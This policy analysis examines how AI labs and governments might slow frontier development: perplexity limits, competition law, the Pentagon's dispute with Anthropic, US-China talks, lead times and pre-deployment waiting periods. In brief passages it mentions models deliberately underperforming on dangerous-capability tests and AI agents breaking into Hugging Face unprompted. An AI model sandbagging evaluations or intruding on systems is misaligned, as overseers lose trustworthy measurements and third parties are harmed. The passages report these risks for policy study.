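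OpenAI has gone further voluntarily. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked him and said this was more than Anthropic had shared. Anthropic published its own record on 4 December, so one company's disclosure seems to have prompted another's within two weeks.

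### Perplexity as a common measure

Pachocki published the figures for developers to use as a shared yardstick, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Each lab would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

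Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th piece of text that actually follows, its average loss over *N* pieces is:

Loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. If it improves to 50%, its perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means a better model, so developers would set a limit by agreeing not to go below a certain perplexity.

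Limits on computing power become weaker each year as developers learn to do more with the same chips. A perplexity limit accounts for these gains because it depends on how good the pretrained model is, however little computing power the developer used to train it. For this reason, an X user whom Mowshowitz links to METR considered perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power, but doubted that it was exactly the right one.

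Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants. Kaplan compares the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on an index of general capability, though the losses in the table are approximate.

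| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss among the OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. A limit at a loss of 0.90 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

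Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. For example, a company could make its model look weaker than it is by training on less of the kind of text that the test uses. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies are improving but can't tell which has the better model. An independent body with a secret test set could fix part of this problem if the companies let it test their unreleased models.

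Finally, a limit on loss might make AI less safe, because it would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve their speed of progress, so a year's worth of improvement would take about 23 months (16 to 34 over the whole range). Ivanov stresses that the result may not transfer to those companies, especially if a cap left them with no other way to improve their models.

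Kaplan's argument also applies to Anthropic's own restraint. If three Sonnet models could gain ten points with almost no change in pretraining loss, a company that delays pretraining for six weeks can still make its existing models considerably more capable in the meantime. The waiting period and the move of staff to safety work partly address this, but Anthropic has not said it will stop reinforcement learning.

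The two companies disagree less than they seem to. Pachocki wanted to use loss alongside other measurements, and Kaplan, who has offered to share data with OpenAI and others, also wants to combine several: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evasion and research speedup are closer to what people fear, but they are also harder to measure, as the disputes over Anthropic's acceleration show. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and a sufficiently capable model might do badly on purpose without being trained to.

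Cheating is easier to define when the limit is a single number. A set of indicators measures the danger better but leaves more room to argue about whether anyone has crossed the line. For a first agreement, a crude limit with a wide safety margin may be better than a precise one that nobody can agree on. Each company also benefits from a measure that restricts its rivals more than itself, and outsiders cannot tell how much this has influenced either proposal.

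### Competition law

Even if the companies agreed on a measure, agreeing to slow down might break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn most agreements between competitors to limit output, regardless of any benefits. A pact to postpone better models could look very similar, because customers would get worse products than competition would have given them. Those customers could sue for three times their losses.

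Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 and said, in effect, that the engineers should take it to Congress. AI companies that slowed down together because racing was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

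Regulators have also acted against competitors for agreeing not to race on technology. In 1969, American car makers settled a government lawsuit accusing them of jointly holding back pollution controls. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. The delay harmed the public in both cases, whereas AI companies would say that delaying superintelligence protected the public. But a judge might be reluctant to rule on that defence, because it would mean deciding how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone.

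The law allows a company to decide on its own to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the autumn. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows them all, and they can generally share information about security threats and develop safety standards.

Pachocki's proposal that each lab adopt the limits individually is probably legally safer than a joint pledge, though the companies would still need to avoid reaching a private understanding. A company's public offer to slow down if its competitors do the same may be both the most useful promise in a stag hunt and the riskiest legally, because it could appear to invite them to collude.

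In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett describe a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers learn of the failure and pause related work, and they all resume once they have adequate safeguards. The scheme has four versions, which rely respectively on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, and legislation. Alaga and Schuett find the idea promising but single out competition law as an obstacle.

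The White House accord probably doesn't remove the legal risk under competition law. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that approval by government officials did not protect an agreement that Congress had not authorised. However, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, with protection from competition claims, and Congress could write an exemption for AI safety. Any of these would make coordinated restraint much easier while leaving companies free to refuse. Competition law therefore doesn't rule out coordination, but it is a reason to involve the government early.

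### Who should set the pace

Karpf would object to much of this even if the evaluators were independent and the agreements legal, because he doesn't think AI companies should regulate themselves. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He adds that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". The history of Anthropic's scaling policy gives his argument some support.

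But Amodei also asks for legislation. In June, three months before Karpf's article, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. His November essay says a law should also include embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and pacing of the frontier.

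Karpf knows that Amodei wants regulation, but complains that it is the kind that gives Anthropic an advantage, by requiring everyone else to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. This suspicion is fair about the testing rules, which would cost Anthropic less than a competitor starting from nothing. It is less convincing about the speed limit, which would probably be the biggest constraint on whichever company was furthest ahead in automating its research. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise quite critical of the essay, strongly agrees on both points.

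Lawsuits might eventually give voluntary promises some force. When American courts decide whether a company took reasonable care, they can consider what others in its industry do. If several developers used outside evaluators and waiting periods, a rival that didn't could have more trouble defending that choice after an accident. This effect would be slow, and it would depend on someone being able to sue after the accident.

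Karpf would prefer the government to use the powers it already has. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harms their products cause. The commission can already act against companies that deceive their customers, and a false public statement about safety might qualify. That could deter a company from announcing a pause and secretly carrying on, but it would not stop a company from openly changing its mind, as Anthropic did in February.

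## Whether governments will join, permit or override restraint

When an AI company slows down, its government can back the decision with law or leave the company alone. It can also undermine the slowdown by funding rivals, buying from them or ordering the company to continue development. In 2026 the American government did or threatened most of these things. China's government has the same options with its own companies, and experts disagree about whether it is trying to build superintelligence.

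### What the Trump administration wants

The Trump administration mainly wants America to stay ahead in AI, and it called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and see little sign that his administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Basu reports that on 29 September 2026, after weeks of calls for a slowdown, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology he thinks will eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

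The White House accord, which AI companies signed, made self-policing the official response to that year's safety failures. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled, but Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord refers vaguely to future laws, so the administration has not ruled out tougher rules.

Self-policing leaves a company free to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did that autumn. But it doesn't make competitors follow, so the commitment problem remains. The autumn delays were too short to show whether the government would tolerate a long pause. A president who believes that whoever wins AI wins might react very differently if the leading American company stopped for a year while Chinese developers caught up.

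### When Washington held models back

The administration has been willing to restrict a model when it saw a security threat. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic unveiled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using them. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover, and potentially exploit, software flaws. Anthropic said the order forced it to take both models down for everyone.

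The government lifted the restrictions after about two and a half weeks, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations that the government had approved. A few days earlier, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request. Trump had also signed an executive order that let the government vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, if their developers agreed.

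These measures show that the government can enforce restraint quickly. But they restricted who could use finished models, and both companies could continue training the next ones, so the measures are more useful against malicious actors than against a race. A government worried about hackers may want to delay a model's release but still want the company to develop the next one as fast as possible, so that the government gets the strongest model first.

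### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in the year, the government had tried to override limits Anthropic had set for itself. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could kill without a human decision.

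*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons for limiting the Pentagon's use of Claude. The company did not think Claude was reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and it argued that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could do with information about Americans. Anthropic had to rely on the contract to enforce these limits because it cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, or alter or switch off a model it has handed over.

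On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

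Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater".

The lost contract's full value was only about 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Hegseth's order to contractors was far more dangerous to the company. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and also sells computing to the military, so if the government had applied the order literally, Amazon would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military. A government with that much power over a developer's suppliers could also use it to stop a developer that refused to slow down.

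Each side has so far won a court ruling. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and misused a law meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. By then the government had dropped much of its original argument that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

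The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a different law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that using Claude in the department's systems posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

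By 10 September, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the rest would soon follow. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, it might not get the work back, since Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any vendor it liked.

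The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable case for changing vendors. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He doesn't explain why contractors should have to cut all ties with such a company, even for non-military work.

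The government also kept talking to the company it had condemned. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, the Pentagon official who had written the case against it emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April Amodei had what Anthropic called productive talks at the White House about Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Anthropic had technology the government wanted and could not easily get elsewhere, and a company that slowed down for long enough would lose that advantage.

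### From limits on use to limits on development

The dispute was about how the military could use a finished model, and Hegseth never asked Anthropic to build the next one faster. The episode is strong evidence that this administration will try to override limits on military use, but only indirect evidence of how it would react to a slowdown.

A slowdown would be harder to override in one way. Anthropic had already handed Claude over and was relying on its customer to keep a promise. If a company had not yet trained a model, the government would have to make its researchers do the work, and they could resign. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not, so his dispute with Anthropic did not settle whether the act could force a company to train a model it considered unsafe.

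In another way, a slowdown by one developer would be easier to defeat, because the government would need only a rival near the frontier. Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The government might not have to fund that rival, because ordinary customers would switch to the better model. If every American developer slowed down together, the Pentagon would have nobody else to buy from. That would give the companies more bargaining power, but also give the government a stronger reason to compel them.

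Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and his underlying objection would apply to either kind of restraint. A company that withheld its next model for a year while China's models improved would also be making a decision that officials consider theirs. They would probably object more strongly as the military came to depend on AI.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to get there before America. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and calls the idea of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of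 the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and gain from policies that help them compete.

China's published plans mostly fit this view. The "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, is mainly about getting people and businesses to use AI, in everything from factories to public services. Its targets are for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government could pursue these targets with models well short of superintelligence. The council's 2017 goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 fits less well, because it is an ambition to lead.

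Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI and that its main obstacle was America's restrictions on chips, not a shortage of money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference that AGI was only the beginning and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Neither proposed slowing down, though Zhipu AI did sign the Seoul commitments. These statements all predate the acceleration and security incidents of 2026, so they may not reflect what the companies think now.

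People who think China is racing can also point out that a government would be unlikely to announce a secret programme. It is harder to tell why China emphasises adoption. Its leaders may think that spreading AI through the economy is worth more than building the most powerful model. Or China may lack the chips to compete at the frontier, in which case it could start racing once it had enough. American restraint would be much safer in the first case than in the second.

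Even if Rendall and colleagues are right, Chinese developers might not slow down. A company with no plan to overtake the leaders can still follow them closely because its customers want better models. It would carry on after an American pause, at least until it had nobody left to copy. Perhaps the most important thing to know about the Chinese government's aims is whether it would pay for such a company to go further.

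### What the September 2026 summit produced

Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

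The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, which makes them sound more ambitious than they are. The Chinese version quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI".

The incident channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without being told to, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident. This would matter more if the two countries came to rely on the threat of sabotage to deter each other, since each would then expect covert cyberattacks. But Beijing would have to believe the explanation, and a government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

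The agreed wording on AI does not limit how capable models may become or how fast companies may develop them. It also does not provide for inspections, so neither side could use it to check whether the other had slowed down. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes the summit as "short on breakthroughs" and notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Xi's statement that AI must develop under human control is more encouraging, but it is compatible with almost any policy.

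Amodei applauded the incident channel and the promise of further cooperation. His own plan would go further, but it also includes "holding the line on export controls".

### How export controls help and hinder

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. This gives American companies more time to slow down without losing their lead. Suppose the controls halve the computing power that a Chinese developer can use for its largest training run. The developer can still match an American model by waiting until better methods have halved the computing needed. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, the extra wait is:

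ln 2 / ln *g* years

That comes to about seven and a half months if the yearly improvement is threefold, and about three and a half months if it is tenfold, which Epoch AI considers most likely. The real gain would be smaller if the developer could buy smuggled chips or if Chinese factories made up part of the shortage.

Export controls on chips also make an agreement harder to reach. China could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to slow down together is meant to freeze its disadvantage in place. The controls also encourage smuggling and the growth of a Chinese chip industry, whose output would not appear in American sales records. Both would make it harder for inspectors to count the chips. Easing the controls is one of the most valuable things America could offer in return for inspections, but it would use up the lead that lets America slow down without being overtaken.

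Amodei can consistently support both export controls and cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. But his plan requires China to accept limits on its AI while getting little relief from chip controls, so the United States would have to offer something else, such as inspections of American data centres.

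American policy has followed neither strategy consistently. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that America is not consistently racing either. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the government was trying to make restraint easier. When Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, he said the government would take 25% of the revenue. Selling the chips on those terms shortens America's lead without getting any Chinese restraint in return.

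### What would show that a government is willing

A government determined to win the race to superintelligence can still say that humans must stay in control of AI. Actions that such a government would avoid are much better evidence of willingness to support restraint.

One such action by the United States would be using the Defense Production Act to shield an agreement to slow down from competition law. Another would be a speed limit that also covered military models. Governments tend to exempt their armed forces, and even the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin notes. It would also be encouraging if the Pentagon kept buying from a company that had delayed its next model for safety reasons. If officials instead threatened that company or paid a competitor to fill the gap, other developers would learn that restraint was risky for them, whatever the White House had said about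 self-policing.

To show it is willing to join in restraint, China could let foreign evaluators test its leading companies' unreleased models, or require those companies to report their largest training runs. Another good sign would be if China obtained many more chips and still used most of them to spread AI through the economy. Rendall and colleagues suggest starting with easier steps, by bringing Chinese experts into international forums on AI safety and sharing safety research. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

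The clearest sign that China was unwilling to join in restraint would be a closed state project that brought together its best researchers and a large share of its chips. A decision to stop releasing open-weight models would be harder to interpret. China might want to hide its progress, but the decision would also keep dangerous models away from malicious actors, as supporters of restraint want.

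Outsiders can also see much less of what happens in China than in the United States. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, and the court's order quoted emails between Amodei and the official he was negotiating with. If Beijing told a Chinese developer to drop a safety limit, people abroad might never hear of it. American officials would therefore probably want inspectors in Chinese data centres before they believed China was slowing down.

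## How much time restraint by the leaders would buy

Suppose the leading developer stops for good while its rivals carry on as before. If the nearest rival is four months behind, it will match the leader's present capability in four months, and superintelligence will arrive four months later. So when followers work independently, a leader that stops can delay the frontier by at most its lead over the next developer that doesn't stop. Stopping for longer than that adds no further delay, because the former follower is then in front.

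Companies that stop together can delay the frontier by at most their joint lead over the next company. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) proposes a fallback plan for using that lead if a global pause can't be secured in time. The companies most worried about alignment would pause together on the brink of superintelligence and "burn the lead" on alignment research, using the very advanced AIs they would have by then. Just before the next company overtook them, they would release a superintelligence that they hoped was aligned. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one. He opposes SURA, his abbreviation for the policy of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, with no plan for what happens if others keep racing.

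A company can use up its lead only once. If it pauses until its rivals catch up, another pause will gain almost no time unless they pause too.

### How far behind the followers are

The leading American companies have similarly capable models. In October 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and Google's best scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI found that an 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models this year corresponded to about four months. At that rate, Google was about six weeks behind.

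Chinese laboratories are further back. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts America's lead over them at about four to eight months. Together these figures give a rough limit on how much delay each group could achieve by stopping.

| Who stops | Next developer | Most the frontier is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | OpenAI | About zero |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Google | About six weeks |
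| All the American companies | Chinese laboratories | 4 to 8 months |

The top two rows could change with any new release. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 less than three weeks after the October scores appeared. But the general pattern is still clear. One American company can gain very little time by holding back alone, while all of them together can gain some months.

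The lag of open-weight models shows how soon a capability reaches everyone, including malicious actors. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Epoch AI has made a similar comparison on its Capabilities Index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index limited to cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that open-weight and proprietary models can complete. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute.

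| What the comparison measures | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch Capabilities Index) | 4 months, on average since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| General capability (Artificial Analysis Progress Index) | 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Length of task | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months in October 2026 | Barry |
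| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months in August 2026 | Semafor |

The model 93 days behind is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Raschka's figure is also an estimate for one of China's best laboratories. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's estimate is close to Epoch AI's, even though Mozilla campaigns for open models and might be expected to overstate how good they are.

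All of these measures have weaknesses. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. The comparisons also leave out private models, and Raschka notes that the leading labs may have privately reached the same scores earlier. A pause at the frontier would start from those private models, so the lead that a pause could use up may be longer than the public record suggests, unless the followers have equally good private models.

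Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on those with secret questions. Trends are even harder to measure than the present gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every model by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. It is therefore uncertain whether the gap is closing, although Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that it had widened slightly since October 2025.

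A half-year lag in hacking ability is not very reassuring. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

### Why the delay could be longer than the lead

All these lags come from a period when the leaders kept advancing and the followers kept copying them. One way to copy is distillation, in which a follower trains its own model to reproduce a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The follower can learn a great deal this way without repeating the leader's research, but the method becomes less effective as the follower's model approaches the leader's. Followers also use algorithms that the leaders have published or failed to keep secret.

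If the leaders stopped, followers would soon run out of things to copy. The AI Futures Project thinks that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It estimates that China, though only four to eight months behind, would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This implies that Chinese developers would move at a third to two thirds of the American pace while catching up. They also have much less hardware. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

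The effect on superintelligence depends on what the leader does next. Let *L* be the follower's lag, in months of progress at the frontier's present pace, and let *f* be the fraction of that pace the follower can manage without a leader to copy. It then catches up after *L*/*f* months. If the leader resumes at full speed at that point, superintelligence arrives *L*/*f* months late. If the leader never resumes, and superintelligence was *X* months away when it stopped, the delay is:

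(*L* + *X*)/*f* − *X*

Suppose the leaders are 12 months from superintelligence, and the followers are six months behind and progress at half the leaders' pace. If the leaders pause and resume once the followers catch up, superintelligence is delayed by 12 months. If they never resume, it is delayed by 24 months. When the followers progress as fast as the leaders (*f* = 1), the delay in both cases equals the lag, *L*, which is the basic limit again.

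So permanent abstention could delay superintelligence by longer than the leader's current lead, but it would let the follower build it first. Someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence should accept that, while someone who mainly fears a Chinese one would resume development. In practice *f* would probably not stay constant, because a follower that had become the leader might attract more money and talent, learn to do its own research, and begin to automate that research.

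### Theft and security

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it immediately gets the model's full capability without paying for the training. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that, for this reason, even storing a powerful model's weights could pose an unacceptable threat.

Theft can eliminate the benefit of a pause. If a leader eight months ahead stops and a rival steals its best model a week later, the rival no longer has to spend eight months catching up. It would still need its own chips and researchers to go further, but it could use the stolen model in its research. Better security makes restraint worth more because the rival has to catch up on its own, and measures that make distillation harder also increase the value of restraint.

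Restraint also gives companies time to improve their security before they have more dangerous models. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against foreign intelligence services. It warns that if they race to superhuman AI without fixing this, China could get the same capabilities almost immediately afterwards. A country that slowed the development of its models and hurried to secure them might have a larger lead by the time they became superhuman. This is a good reply to the claim that every month of delay gives China a month to catch up, provided the companies use the time for security. Anthropic gave security as one of its reasons for delaying pretraining in November.

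Withholding a finished model from the public also stops outsiders from distilling it, but the developer can still use it for its own research. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against this strategy unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise the capability gap between the company's hidden models and those outsiders can see may grow, and the public has less warning of what is coming.

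### Why it could be shorter

Pausing one part of AI development may delay overall progress very little. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff can keep running experiments and looking for better algorithms, and the delayed training run can use whatever they find. The run can also use more chips, since worldwide additions of AI computing capacity are doubling every nine months. If Anthropic had stopped all capabilities work for six weeks, its own progress would have been delayed by closer to six weeks.

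A waiting period targets the use of AI to improve AI, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Research continues during the wait because the developer keeps using its previous model, though that model helps slightly less than the new one would.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that better AI assistance doubles the pace of research every six months. Researchers who always have to use models 60 days older than the best ones would then work at about 80% of the pace they would otherwise reach. With a 14-day wait, they would work at 95%. If AI assistance doubles the pace every two months instead, the figures are about 50% and 85%. A waiting period therefore slows research more when progress is faster, which is when the danger is greatest. Sceptics who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development would also give up little by accepting a waiting period, because it would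 have little effect if they are right.

The losses also accumulate, so a 14-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 14 days. The wait applies again to each new model, and slower research means that the next model arrives later and starts helping with research later.

The details determine how easily a company could get around such a rule. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, before the waiting period starts. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The wait would start at around ten days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as the behaviour of large groups of agents, take longer to appear in tests. Meanwhile, the developer could continue training the model. annawang considered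 blocking further training too, but feared that developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and that better algorithms would accumulate during the wait and cause a jump afterwards.

### What the models predict

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. Lifland gives the project's own estimates for two earlier milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The first two delay columns show Lifland's medians, and the last shows Gould and Bostock's results.

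| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The agreement between the two sources is weak confirmation, because they use the same model.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, if no progress took place during them. He regards both assumptions as generous, and Gould and Bostock's result of 37 days supports him. They say the effect is small because the model already in use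 is only slightly behind the new one.

Even the figures in the table depend on favourable assumptions. The 14-day estimates assume that the developer keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Lifland calls it generous to assume that a 60 to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. Amodei proposes the wait only for models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by releasing many slightly better models. annawang's version closes this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait, so small improvements eventually add up to enough to trigger a new wait.

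Anthropic's 14-day wait also does not bind OpenAI or Google, and with rivals this close, a month's delay at Anthropic would hardly delay the frontier. Amodei wants the law to require the longer wait of frontier companies. The relevant lead would then be the one over China. Häggström objects that a company that might destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay that. Short leads don't refute this moral claim, but they mean that one company acting alone might gain the world very little time.

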